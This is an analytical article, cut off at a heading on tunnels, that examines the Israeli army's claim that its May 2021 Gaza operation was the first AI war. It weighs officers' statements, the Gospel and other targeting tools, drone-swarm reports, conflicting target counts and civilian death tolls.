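# The claim that Israel's 2021 Gaza operation was the "first AI war"

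## The May 2021 fighting and the army's earlier work on automated targeting

In May 2021 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) fought Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the two main armed groups in the Gaza Strip, for eleven days. The IDF then called the campaign the first artificial-intelligence war. According to Ahronheim's *The AI game changer* (2021), a feature in The Jerusalem Post, the army had relied heavily on machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer, to find and strike targets.

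### Eleven days from the air

Israel named the campaign Operation Guardian of the Walls. It began on 10 May, when Hamas fired rockets at Jerusalem, and ended on 21 May with a ceasefire that Egypt brokered. The Washington Institute's *A Military Assessment of the Israel-Hamas Conflict*, which Grant Rumley and Neri Zilber wrote just after the ceasefire, attributes the timing to Palestinian politics. The Palestinian leadership had called off legislative elections, there were protests in Jerusalem, and Hamas saw a chance to pose as the city's protector at the expense of its rival Fatah.

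Both sides fought mostly at a distance. Hamas and Islamic Jihad launched about 4,300 rockets, roughly 390 a day compared with 90 a day in the 2014 war, and often fired dozens at once at the same place to overwhelm Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-interception system. Israeli aircraft targeted commanders in their homes, rocket workshops, the tunnel network under Gaza (which Israelis call the Metro), and multi-storey buildings that the army said housed command posts and weapons research. According to Ahronheim, no Israeli troops manoeuvred inside the Strip. The army called up only about 7,000 reservists, mainly for intelligence work and Iron Dome.

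The absence of a ground advance matters for the claim because an air force can hit only what someone has already located or what reveals its position by firing, while soldiers moving through a city find much of their enemy by running into him. The Israeli plan increased the need for located targets. Herzi Halevy, a former head of the army's Southern Command, had designed it to deliver massed fire faster than in earlier rounds and with more precise intelligence, so the army had to get through a long list of targets quickly.

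### From raw intelligence to a strike

A target in this sense is a file containing a location, the evidence that something or someone there is a lawful object of attack, and a set of approvals. In a public statement on its data tools, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says the information comes from satellite and aerial imagery, intercepted communications, human informants, airborne and ground sensors, enemy documents and open sources. An analyst compares these and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective, meaning something that by its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. A person qualifies by belonging to an organised armed group or by taking a direct part in hostilities. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's finding.

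The army keeps researched and approved targets for a future war in a target bank. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, described the traditional rules for adding a target. Analysts needed at least two independent sources and had to keep updating the information, and both a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the proposal. A target could be as specific as one floor of an apartment building.

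The Jerusalem Post (2023), after visiting the unit that runs the bank, reported that its peacetime entries are mostly command centres, lookout posts and places where Hamas or the Lebanese group Hezbollah makes or stores weapons. Before a strike, analysts check again that the target is still there and that no civilians have moved in. The newspaper gives the example of Jamaa Tahla, the head of Hamas's cyber command, who was killed in a strike on 12 May 2021. Israeli intelligence had collected information on him in peacetime and verified it again close to the day of the strike.

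Under the army's procedures, an operational commander decides separately whether to attack a target in the bank, after legal and humanitarian advice, and every strike requires an individual estimate of the expected civilian harm. The IDF published its statement to rebut press reports about its conduct in the war that began in October 2023. The statement is good evidence of what the rules require, but much weaker evidence of what officers do when they are in a hurry.

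### The shortage

In earlier conflicts the air force ran out of known targets after a few weeks, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for the London defence institute RUSI. The Jerusalem Post reports that analysts built the target bank in peacetime and that it shrank once fighting started, because aircraft destroyed the best targets in the first days and Hamas moved people and weapons out of the hiding places Israel had found. Rocket crews still exposed themselves by firing, but finding a commander's new hideout or a new command post required fresh intelligence that the army could not produce in time.

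The pattern predated the Gaza wars. The National Interest's *Israel's Operation Protective Edge* describes the first night of the 2006 war in Lebanon, when the Israeli air force used information it had spent six years compiling and, by some claims, destroyed half of Hezbollah's medium-range rockets. It never repeated that success, and Hezbollah kept firing the longer-range rockets that Israeli intelligence had missed. The 2014 war in Gaza went much the same way.

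Making targets by hand was slow. In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, said that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. The Jerusalem Post puts the old rate higher, at ten targets in ten days of work. Perhaps the newspaper was counting a whole unit and Mimran one team within it. Either rate is low compared with the 1,500 targets that Israel said it struck in May 2021.

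Extra capacity changed the kind of target as well as the number, which a count of targets does not show. When each file took weeks of work, the army focused on senior commanders and dropped weak leads. The Jerusalem Post's example of a weak lead is a low-ranking fighter reported to be near a small, half-hidden "green and orange wall". Once searches took less work, such a person became worth looking for. The Jerusalem Post acknowledged that this could bring more errors or lower standards, and reported the army's belief that its standards were higher than ever.

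### Data work before 2021

The army has been interested in automated targeting since at least 2010, when Aviv Kochavi, then the head of Military Intelligence, began to use data mining. After failures of communication in the 2006 war, Unit 8200, Military Intelligence's signals-intelligence unit, and the Mossad, Israel's foreign spy agency, built a shared database known as "the pool". According to The Washington Post, Unit 8200's leaders considered hiring the American data company Palantir but chose to write their own software. Hamas members often said "batikh" (watermelon) when they meant a bomb, and early tools could not tell those conversations from conversations about fruit.

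By 2017 officers were discussing some of this openly. Nurit Cohen Inger, who oversaw the introduction of AI in the army's computing branch, told Lappin, in *Artificial Intelligence Shapes the IDF in Ways Never Imagined*, that algorithms already analysed live video from surveillance cameras and helped with audio and text, and that human commanders would keep the final decision. Inger also said that during the 2014 war the army had analysed rocket launches and enemy behaviour in real time to predict the next 24 hours. The episode shows that predictive software had a part in a Gaza war seven years before the army made its claim, but it does not settle which war was first, because Inger spoke of complex algorithms without saying whether they learned from data.

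The larger change came in 2019, when Kochavi became chief of staff and ordered the creation of a single body for producing targets. In March the army announced that it had opened the Targets Center (also called the "Targeting Center" or "Targeting Directorate" in English-language sources). Israel National News and IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019) carried the same announcement. According to the announcement, the center had been running for about a month, was working on Gaza first, and would be the first such body to combine data science and machine learning to acquire targets.

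It is hard to say how much of the later speed came from software, because the army changed several things at once. In a 2022 speech reported in JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022), Kochavi said the center had needed almost no new sensors and had connected the existing ones to AI. But the center also brought 200 trained targeting soldiers together in one place. The Jerusalem Post reported that they had previously worked at scattered sites, sometimes withheld information from one another, and passed targets to the air force over a special red telephone to someone who wrote them down by hand. The newspaper judged that without the change in personnel, the technology would have achieved much less. A comparison of output before and after 2019 therefore reflects both the reorganisation and the algorithms.

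The center was part of Momentum, the army's broader multi-year plan to create what Ahronheim calls a "smart army" and use AI to enlarge the target bank. According to the Belgian research institute GRIP (2025), the plan aimed to cut the time between detecting a target with a sensor and destroying it to seconds.

The analysts came from new training courses. Kabir (2019), in *The Israeli Military Is Now Training Big Data Analysts*, reported that the Intelligence Corps' first class of specialised data analysts finished in April 2019. One of their first jobs was to trace Hamas's money. Gazan merchants gave money changers cash, which went to Hamas, and the money changers paid for the merchants' imports from accounts abroad that held Hamas funds. An officer said that finding the merchants took long hours with spreadsheets and many searches, so some of the "data revolution" was ordinary office work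 by people who could program.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is a Unit 8200 system that recommends targets to analysts. It won a top innovation award in 2020, which Brumfiel gives as one of its earliest public mentions. The IDF says it first used the system operationally in the 2021 fighting.

### "The Human-Machine Team"

In the summer of 2020, Kochavi chose Yossi Sariel to lead Unit 8200. Sariel took command in February 2021, three months before the war. During an earlier sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington, he had written a short book on AI and national security. It came out in 2021 under the name "Brigadier General Y.S."

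The pen name hid the writer's identity for about three years. In April 2024 *'Lavender'*, Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, confirmed that the writer was the commander of Unit 8200. Days later *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, by Davies and McKernan in The Guardian, named him as Sariel. Siman-Tov's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* had provided a clue in 2022, when it credited "the commander of Unit 8200" with a view that appears in nearly the same words on the book's opening pages.

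*The Human-Machine Team* (Y.S., 2021) argues that people and machines should work as a team, because a machine can draw information from large amounts of data better than people can but does not understand context, has no ethics and cannot think "out of the box". The part on targeting applies this to a war with Hezbollah, which hides tens of thousands of rocket launchers among civilians. Y.S. argues that to win, an army must leave its enemy worse off each day than the day before, which takes a steady supply of new targets after the war has begun. Y.S. imagines having 80,000 targets ready before the war and 1,500 new ones each day. These would be "targets in context", meaning the army would know where a launcher was, whether fighters were manning it, and when it could strike without harming civilians.

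Y.S. argues that people cannot do this. Preparing 80,000 targets would take thousands of investigators several years, and within weeks or months nobody would know which files were still valid. Hiring more staff during the war would not help either, because the "human bottleneck" is that people are too slow both at finding new targets and at deciding whether to approve them. Y.S. proposes a "targets machine" that uses all the army's data and sensors to predict where targets are and to keep checking whether they are still relevant. Y.S. calls the results "mutual decisions" of human and machine.

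Software can plainly speed up the search for targets, but approval is slow because a person has to understand the evidence and answer for the judgement, and the book itself acknowledges that the machine lacks context and ethics. At 1,500 targets a day, somebody would have to approve slightly more than one a minute, day and night. The phrase "mutual decisions" does not explain how a person could do that and still exercise judgement. The book is limited as evidence about May 2021, since it sets its scenario in 2035 and describes a machine proposed for the army. It does establish that the officer in charge of Unit 8200 during the fighting saw human approval, as well as human research, as something to speed up.

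### Advice and attack

The phrase "AI war" easily suggests autonomous weapons. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, gives the usual definition of these as weapons that can identify, track and attack targets without further human intervention. Some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find something to hit, come close to this definition, although soldiers usually approve their attacks. Defensive systems can be more autonomous. An executive of the Israeli arms maker Rafael told Ahronheim that Windbreaker, which protects tanks, has to recognise and destroy an incoming shell within a few seconds, too fast for any human brain. Iron Dome allows slightly more time and keeps a person involved.

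A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) therefore classifies the IDF's targeting tools as "nonweaponized" AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also classes the Gospel as decision support. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for keeping such categories separate because a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. The worry about an autonomous drone is that no person decides, while the worry about a system like the Gospel is whether the person deciding has enough time and information to disagree.

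The army's targeting claims in 2021 concerned decision support, which can range from software that flags an area for a closer look to software that delivers a finished target for approval. Sylvia, writing for RUSI after the Gospel became widely known, thought it was more likely to be closer to the first kind. Sylvia reasoned that software producing finished targets would have to weigh the reliability of many kinds of sources at once, and that commanders would probably not trust it without extensive human checks, which would take up part of the time saved. This is an outsider's inference from how armies generally behave. The IDF similarly says that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to look into, and that the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion before calling anything a target.

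## What officers said between May and July 2021, and the systems they named

On 27 May 2021, six days after the ceasefire, The Jerusalem Post published *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war* by Ahronheim. Much of the English-language coverage in the following weeks drew on this article.

### Who called it an AI war

The headline states as fact that the campaign was the world's first AI war. In the opening sentence, Ahronheim writes only that the Israeli military "is calling" it the first artificial-intelligence war, and she names no spokesman or document. The only person she quotes on the subject is an unnamed senior officer in the Intelligence Corps. In a statement that The EurAsian Times, a defence news site, reprinted at length, the officer said that AI had for the first time been "a key component and power multiplier in fighting the enemy" and called the operation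 "a first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF". This is a narrower claim than the headline's, because it compares the operation with the Israeli army's own earlier campaigns and leaves open whether another army had done something similar.

The officer's other two quoted remarks do not mention AI. In one, the officer describes a "multidisciplinary center", presumably the Targets Center of 2019, that produced hundreds of targets as the fighting developed. In the other, the officer credits the mapping of Hamas's tunnels to years of work and to cooperation between intelligence staff and units in the field. Ahronheim describes the software in her own words and does not say who gave her the information.

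### What each system did

The army pooled everything it had collected on the armed groups in Gaza on one data platform, which it had built before the war by adapting commercial technology. To do this, Military Intelligence moved data from various older systems into a new cloud, changed the classification rules that slowed sharing, and disbanded some units that were ineffective or would not cooperate, according to JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021). Retired American officers wrote the report for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America and learned this from briefings on a visit to Israel, so it is also the army's account.

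Soldiers in the research division of Military Intelligence used the Gospel's recommendations to produce what the army calls quality targets, which they passed to the air force. Ahronheim does not report how many recommendations the Gospel made, how long an analyst spent on each, or what share the analysts rejected. The rejection rate would have been especially useful because it would help show how much the analysts screened the software's suggestions.

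Alchemist was a defensive tool that used machine learning to warn soldiers of possible attacks by Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Every unit commander in the field had it on a tablet. The article includes only one case in which a warning can be compared with an event. Staff Sergeant Omer Tabib, the only Israeli soldier to die in the fighting, died in an attack outside the border community of Netiv Ha'asara. Troops had received an alert that anti-tank fire might target their jeeps there, and the army was investigating what went wrong. Ahronheim describes the attack directly after Alchemist but does not say that the alert came from the system. If it did, the warning was correct but failed to protect him, perhaps because it was too vague to act on or because commanders had seen many like it.

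Soldiers evidently needed help with the volume of information. Ahronheim reported in her July follow-up, *The AI game changer*, that an army computing unit had sent people to the Gaza Division to help soldiers and commanders understand the data they were getting.

Soldiers developed Depth of Wisdom, the third Unit 8200 program named in the May article, and used it during the fighting. Ahronheim does not say what it was used for, nor do the outlets that repeated the name over the next few days.

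Unit 9900, the satellite and mapping unit, could detect changes in terrain automatically. Software of this kind compares pictures of the same ground taken at different times and flags differences, such as freshly dug soil, so it needs frequent pictures. The IDF said it imaged every point in Gaza at least ten times a day, according to *IDF brags of waging 'first AI war'*, a 28 May report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The Post article does not include this figure.

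Ahronheim's example is a group of 14 rocket launchers next to a school, which Unit 9900 soldiers found in satellite images. The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021) includes an Israeli drone photograph of 14 underground launchpads in a schoolyard, probably the same ones. Ahronheim writes that the army could detect launching positions and hit them "after firing", which was too late to stop the first rockets. Finding a launchpad after its first salvo was still useful because Hamas and Islamic Jihad had built some for repeated use.

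AI's role is least clear in the mapping of the Metro tunnels. Military sources told Ahronheim that they knew almost everything about hundreds of kilometres of tunnels, including their depth, thickness and routes, and had based the attack plan on that knowledge. She attributes the map to a huge intelligence effort with help from "Big Data", which combined all the sources into one picture. That can be done without machine learning, and she does not say whether the IDF used any. The IDF acknowledged that it had not destroyed the whole network but said that Hamas would find it nearly impossible to use again.

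### The effects the army claimed

According to Ahronheim, the army had gathered thousands of targets in the two years before the war and gathered hundreds more during it, including launchers aimed at Tel Aviv and Jerusalem. Accounts of how the army found those hundreds changed. In May the quoted officer credited the new center. A day later RT credited the Gospel, which it described as having flagged hundreds of targets in real time. In July Ahronheim repeated several of her May sentences almost word for word, but wrote that the army had found the hundreds "thanks to programs" from Unit 8200.

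The May article does not support a figure for the Gospel alone. Some of the new targets probably came from watching rockets take off. JINSA describes F-35 aircraft, drones and tanks collecting information during combat on launches and fighters' movements. This was most useful in the second half of the campaign, when the army had used up much of its prewar target list. It produced several hundred targets within days, work that could previously have taken a year. JINSA credits AI with part of this, but the sensors and the network that carried their data to combat units also contributed.

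The army also believed that AI had shortened the fighting, because it had gathered targets quickly "using super-cognition", a term Ahronheim does not define. She also links AI to precision, writing that the air force used AI-analysed data to choose the right munition for an apartment, a tunnel or a building. One strike killed Bassem Issa, Hamas's brigade commander for Gaza City, in a tunnel under a high-rise surrounded by six schools and a clinic. She reports no civilian casualties from that strike but does not say what AI contributed to it.

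The article gives inconsistent figures for the militants the army killed, with more than 150 in one passage and more than 100, attributed to the IDF, in a later one. A companion piece in The Jerusalem Post on how Military Intelligence saw the war uses only the lower figure. It also reports that Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, spoke of more than 80 dead, 57 from Hamas and 22 from Islamic Jihad, though these add up to 79. The companion piece never mentions AI, and attributes the army's success in stopping planned attacks to "superior intelligence" and cooperation with other security bodies.

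### A house in Rafah

A second account appeared in Israel in late May, in Ynetnews' *How data and AI drove the IDF operation in Gaza*. In it, a senior intelligence official calls the operation an artificial intelligence war in which the IDF had for the first time adopted "what can be described as machine learning". The official credits Kochavi, the chief of staff, and Tamir Heiman, the head of Military Intelligence. This official is also unnamed and could be the officer who spoke to Ahronheim, so the two articles may both quote the same person. The army had already announced machine learning for its targeting center in 2019, so the official may have meant its first use in a war.

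Most of the Ynetnews article describes one strike from inside an "attack cell", a room where army intelligence staff and operatives of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, watched live drone video together. The army ran dozens of these cells during the campaign. The strike targeted the house of Muhammad Bawab, who led Hamas's East Rafah Brigade and, according to the Israelis, used his home as a command post. He was in a tunnel and his family had moved out.

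After an aircraft fired a small warning rocket at the roof, the drone's operator noticed a group of people under a palm tree near the house, and the cell's chief officer stopped the attack. A Shin Bet operative then phoned a neighbour, whose number the agency had obtained before the operation, and told him in Arabic to get away because a one-ton bomb was coming. Most of the group left, but the operator saw that three people had stayed. The cell had an aircraft hit the road nearby with a missile that does not scatter shrapnel, and the three ran. The head of the cell nodded to another officer, who gave the pilot permission to drop the bomb.

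In the scene Ynetnews describes, people look at a screen and talk to each other, and no software makes or recommends a decision. AI may have helped to find the house or to establish that Hamas was using it, but Ynetnews does not say so, and Bawab was a known commander whose address an intelligence service could have learned without AI. Many senior officials said that cooperation between the army and the Shin Bet played a crucial role in the fighting. That cooperation included analysing large amounts of data, so the account does not rule out AI.

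Military officials also told Ynetnews that their largest failure was not preventing the rocket and mortar barrages. They were working on a way to stop large salvos without sending in ground troops. The army had just presented its ability to find launchers as one of the achievements of the AI war.

### The drone swarm

Neither of these May articles mentions a drone swarm. The army kept the swarm's use secret during the fighting and later allowed partial publication. On 13 June, Defense Update, a defence trade site, published Eshel's *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets* (2021). According to Eshel, the Paratroopers Brigade had converted a mortar-support company into a "seek-and-destroy" company with drones from the Israeli manufacturer Elbit Systems. He reports that the company carried out more than 30 missions and destroyed dozens of targets several kilometres inside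 Gaza. His details need some care, since he dates the swarm's debut to 6 May, four days before the operation began, and describes the conflict as lasting 15 days.

The Times of Israel published its own account on 10 July, drawing partly on an interview that the company's commander, "Maj. Mem", had given to the Israeli news site Walla. It reported that small flocks of quadcopters flew over southern Gaza, each drone watching its own patch of ground. When a drone detected a rocket or mortar launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the launch site. The commander said that the swarms had flown more than 30 sorties, gathering intelligence and helping "other drones to carry out attacks". In this account the swarms located targets for other forces to attack. Eshel reports that the swarms also struck targets themselves, but only after people at the company's command post had assessed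 and selected them.

It is unclear from public accounts how sophisticated the swarm was. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, told The Times of Israel that aircraft count as a swarm only if they communicate and coordinate to some extent, which covers a wide range. An operator might fly one of five drones while the others copy it, or one drone in a swarm of 50 might decide by itself to send five of them to a certain street. StrategyPage (2021), a military affairs site, noted in August that Israel had given few details of the quadcopter or its software. RealClearDefense's *Swarm Talk* acknowledges that little is known about the event but still calls it "a true drone swarm" whose members made collective decisions, with no clear basis for that conclusion.

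Two specialists were more cautious. Inbar called the attacks a milestone but said it was unclear whether they were the world's first by a drone swarm. In the New Scientist report that spread the story worldwide, Arthur Holland of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research said the systems "probably fall quite far short" of the large, intelligent swarms that could one day disrupt warfare. He added that, if confirmed, they were still a step up in autonomy.

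The swarm and the "AI war" label had different origins. The Times of Israel credits the label to Military Intelligence and explains it by the software that helped analysts search satellite and aerial images for launchpads. It then describes the drones, which belonged to an infantry brigade, as one use of AI in the fighting. Other outlets linked the two more closely. On 2 July, Dunhill's (2021) *First "AI War"*, on the popular-science site IFLScience, put the label and the swarm in one headline. All Israel News' *Israel's war with Gaza considered the first artificial intelligence military conflict* presented the drones as the reason for the label. It added that this was believed to be the first use of AI in a 21st-century conflict. Dunhill's article mentions a United Nations report about an AI-guided drone that may have attacked people in Libya the year before, which undercuts that claim.

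The most exaggerated version is in an incident database of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The AI-generated summary in *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021) describes "fully autonomous" drones that identified and attacked targets without human intervention after launch, killing numerous militants. The company commander had said that the swarms helped other drones to attack. The page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a reader who finds it through a search could easily mistake it for an OECD finding.

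### Repetition and doubt

The references to supercomputers show how little new reporting lay behind much of the coverage. The original article in The Jerusalem Post mentions "supercomputing" in its subheading but not in its text. Before the end of May, The EurAsian Times wrote that the IDF fed intelligence "into its supercomputers". In July, Dunhill wrote that the army had used "AI and supercomputers" to identify targets, and The EurAsian Times' *Not Only Iron Dome, But Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ensured Israel's Stupendous Success* combined the supercomputers with the drone swarm. None of these articles named a supercomputer or described a task that needed one.

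RT also wrongly reported that 243 civilians had been killed. The Gaza health ministry's count of at least 243 Palestinians killed included fighters. The EurAsian Times's May report included older material about an app that an army software unit had built after the 2014 war to predict rocket launches, which is useful background but not evidence about 2021.

In July, The Jerusalem Post published an article on drone swarms that quoted IFLScience's sentence about what the Israelis "are calling the first artificial intelligence (AI) war", a phrase the newspaper had helped to spread. The newspaper also wrote that this was the first AI war "from Israel's perspective", which is closer to what the unnamed officer had said than the headline in May was. It noted that Gaza is small and that nobody contested Israel's control of the air, so the technology had not yet been used against a stronger enemy.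 In October, JINSA repeated the label and attributed it to the Israeli military.

The Russian state broadcaster RT suggested that Israel's critics would see the announcement as "more of a sales pitch", since Israeli companies advertise their weapons abroad as "battle-tested". RT has its own reasons to present Israel this way, but at least one admirer of the campaign openly made the same commercial connection. Avi Kalo, who had served 25 years in Military Intelligence, wrote for the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that the operation would go down in history as the first real test of "human-machine relations" in a military campaign. He urged the commercial and military intelligence communities to "seize the business opportunities". Kalo credited AI-based target recognition with helping to eliminate more than 70 rocket squads before they could fire, but gave no source for the number. He also acknowledged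 that the air force did not fully eliminate the launchers or the stockpiles.

In Ahronheim's July article, Irit Idan, head of research and development at the Israeli arms company Rafael, called AI a buzzword that "everyone is using" and said the field dates from the 1950s. She said that the machine learning of 2000 to 2020 could not explain how it reached an answer, and that companies were only now trying to build systems that could. In her view, anyone who wants to act on a machine's output has to understand the reasons for it. She was speaking about AI in general, and neither she nor the officers who described the Gospel that summer said whether it showed analysts why it had recommended a target.

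## Whether the figures and results bear the claim out

The case for calling the operation an AI war rests mostly on how quickly the army found new targets. Officials have since given widely different figures for that speed.

### Five counts of targets

In May 2021 officers spoke only of "hundreds" of targets found during the fighting. In November 2022 Kochavi, who was still chief of staff, told a Military Intelligence conference that the army now needed "a month or two, depending on the arena" to identify as many targets as it once had in a year, according to JNS. Three months later Colonel Yoav, who commanded data science and AI in Unit 8200, said in a talk reported by the Jerusalem Post that new digital methods had "helped produce" 200 targets in ten days of fighting. He said that producing that many had at times taken almost a year.

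The largest figure comes from Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, a June 2023 interview with Kochavi after he had left the army. He said that the Targets Center had generated 100 new targets a day during the operation, compared with 50 a year in Gaza in the past, and that the army had attacked half of the new targets. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), which draws on a visit to the unit that spring, reports about 100 targets found and approved in ten days of work, up from 10 before 2019.

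| Who and when | New rate | Old rate | Speed-up | New targets in the operation | Share of 1,500 struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, May 2021 | "hundreds" in 11 days | not given | unknown | 200 to 900 | 13 to 60% |
| Kochavi, November 2022 | a year's output in one or two months | not given | 6 to 12 times | unknown | unknown |
| Yoav, February 2023 | 200 in 10 days | about 200 a year | about 36 times | 200 | 13% |
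| Kochavi, June 2023 | 100 a day | 50 a year | 730 times | 1,100, half attacked | 37% |
| The Jerusalem Post, 2023 | 100 in 10 days | 10 in 10 days | 10 times | 110 | 7% |

The last two columns are calculations. Except in Kochavi's 2023 row, they assume that the army struck every new target. The final row also applies a 2023 rate to the 2021 war.

Kochavi's figures imply a 730-fold speed-up, twenty times what Yoav's imply. Kochavi's new rate is five times Yoav's (100 targets a day against 20), and his old rate is a quarter of Yoav's (50 a year against 200). The Jerusalem Post's old rate works out at 365 a year, so the three accounts of the army's output before the reform differ by up to sevenfold. Kochavi's 50 is close to what Mimran, the former government adviser, estimated for a team of 20 officers. If Kochavi had such a team in mind, he was comparing it with a directorate of "hundreds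 of officers and soldiers", and much of the gain came from having more people.

Yoav and Kochavi were probably not counting the same thing during the war either. Yoav spoke for the data scientists of one unit, so his 200 targets could be part of Kochavi's larger total. Kochavi may also have presented a peak rate as an average. At 100 targets a day, eleven days would produce 1,100, but he said the rate applied "once this machine was activated" and did not say when that was. Two days at that rate would produce Yoav's 200, and five would produce 500, which fits the several hundred that JINSA's report described for the second half of the campaign.

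A bigger problem is that "target" may not mean the same thing in peacetime and wartime counts. Peacetime entries in the bank are usually fixed sites, while wartime targets, as The Jerusalem Post notes, may be moving. A launcher that has just fired in view of a drone takes far less research than a commander's hideout. If the wartime counts include launchers, any army with enough drones would find targets much faster from the first day of a war, with or without machine learning. Kochavi may have been describing routine work in his 2022 statement and war in his 2023 one. Starting from 50 targets a year, his 2022 ratio works out to 50 every month or two, and his 2023 figure to 50 every twelve hours.

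No official has said whether the 100 targets a day were recommended or approved. It is also unclear why the army did not attack half of them. Analysts may have rejected them, the people may have moved, or the ceasefire may have begun before the army could strike.

People have also dropped qualifications when repeating the figures. In Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, the researcher Liran Antebi says the IDF "produced 200 quality targets in 12 days". This is almost certainly Yoav's number with two days added and the word "helped" removed, so it does not independently confirm his figure.

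### Where the 1,500 comes from

The total of 1,500 targets struck comes from the army's spokesman, Hidai Zilberman, who summed up the campaign on the morning of the ceasefire. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Escalation from the Gaza Strip* (2021) reproduces his breakdown, which includes about 600 attacks on rocket and mortar launchers, nine multi-storey buildings, 11 buildings of Hamas's internal security forces and five banks. On the same day, *Israeli Army Says Gaza Targets Struck Sets Back Hamas Military Capabilities* (Wrobel, 2021) gave the total as 1,600. The difference hardly affects the shares, but nobody outside the army has checked either number or explained what counts as one target.

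Even by Kochavi's figures, nearly two-thirds of the targets the army hit were not newly found. Gross (2021) reported in The Times of Israel that the army had already bombed more than 750 targets by 14 May, half the final total in under four days. Most of those targets presumably came from the bank that analysts had filled before the war.

AI may also have contributed to the other two-thirds, since some of the prewar bank must have passed through the Targets Center's software, but no official has said how much. The counts above cover only the targets that were new during the fighting, which are also the ones the army publicized.

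### Civilian deaths

Kochavi told Ynetnews that a senior general had once complained that artificial intelligence "doesn't win wars". After the operation Kochavi asked him, "So, what were you saying?" A long list of targets does not settle whether the general was right. The army wanted the targets so that it could weaken Hamas quickly while killing few civilians, and there is evidence on both aims.

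A senior army officer told Wrobel that the civilian ratio would probably be "much lower than in previous operations" once official casualty numbers appeared, especially considering how crowded Gaza is. A second official said that at least 200 militants had been killed and that Hamas removed insignia from its dead to disguise them. The army also cited its warnings by telephone and by small rockets fired at roofs.

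The death counts agree fairly well on the total. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 256 deaths by early June. The United Nations' *Israeli practices affecting the human rights of the Palestinian people* (2021) gives 258, at least 129 of them civilians, and attributes at least 16 of the deaths to Palestinian rockets that probably fell short. *Words Fail Us* (2021), by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, counts 232 people killed by Israel. Of these, 137 had taken no part in the hostilities, 90 had, and the status of five was uncertain. The Palestinian rights group Al-Haq gives a higher civilian figure, 151 out of 240.

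The most useful Israeli count is the Meir Amit center's *An analysis of the names of Gazans killed*, because its researchers went through the dead name by name. They attributed 236 deaths to Israeli attacks and linked 114 of those people, or 48 percent, to armed groups. The 114 include 25 members of Fatah, and the researchers acknowledge that it was hard to tell how many of these had fought. Without them the number falls to 89, almost the same as B'Tselem's 90. The two organisations have opposite sympathies, and much of their disagreement is over whether to count those 25 men.

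Neither count supports the army's figure of 200 militants killed. The Meir Amit researchers list 52 children, 38 women and five people aged 70 or over with no link to an armed group. Adding 200 militants would bring the total to 295, which is 59 more than the number of people they found Israel had killed. Some fighters may be missing from the lists, since Hamas was still removing bodies from tunnels after the ceasefire, but 59 would be a lot to miss.

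In his 2022 speech, Kochavi claimed that Israel's recent Gaza conflicts had the world's lowest ratio of combatant to civilian casualties, 1:2, compared with 1:7 in other wars fought by Western armies. JNS does not report how he arrived at either figure. Read literally, his ratio means two civilians per combatant, which is worse than B'Tselem's figure for 2021 (about 1.5) and the Meir Amit center's (about 1.1).

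Airwars' *Why did they bomb us* (2021) cites B'Tselem's count of at least 2,374 Palestinian civilians killed in four major operations since 2008. The 137 killed in 2021 are less than 6 percent of that, so the army can fairly say that this campaign killed far fewer civilians than the worst ones. But even without new software, one would expect eleven days of air strikes to kill fewer civilians than the 2014 war, which lasted 50 days and included a ground invasion. The officer's claim was also about the ratio, for which he gave Wrobel no figures.

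One attack caused about a third of the civilian deaths. At about one in the morning on 16 May, Israeli aircraft struck al-Wahda Street and its surroundings in Gaza City for four minutes. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza Apparent War Crimes During May Fighting* (2021) found that missiles hit the road or pavement beside three multi-storey residential buildings, which then collapsed, and that the attack killed 44 civilians, 18 of them children. The UN counted 45 dead, all civilians, and several eyewitnesses said there was no warning.

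The army said it had aimed at tunnels and an underground command centre. Human Rights Watch judged the attack unlawful because the army had produced no evidence of a military target there or of its importance. The Algemeiner's *IDF Says Human Rights Watch Report ‘Recycled Disproven Claims’* reported that the army rejected the findings. According to Airwars' assessment of the strike, the army spokesman Jonathan Conricus had earlier told The New York Times that aircraft fired 11 missiles along a 200-yard stretch. He said the bombs exploded deep underground and unexpectedly dislodged a building's foundations, which he called "a freak event". He also said the army had not known exactly where the command centre was or how far it reached under the nearby buildings.

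Without that one attack, B'Tselem's ratio falls from about 1.5 civilians per fighter to about one. A ratio that a single night can shift by a third is a poor test of any technology. There are also too many other explanations for whatever restraint the campaign showed. The overwhelming majority of strikes used precision weapons, and the army warned and evacuated the high-rise blocks before destroying them. In the Rafah strike, a drone operator noticed the people under the palm tree. No public evidence connects AI to the choice of target at al-Wahda Street, so the deaths there are not evidence that the software failed, though they do count against the army's account of its intelligence.

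### The tunnels

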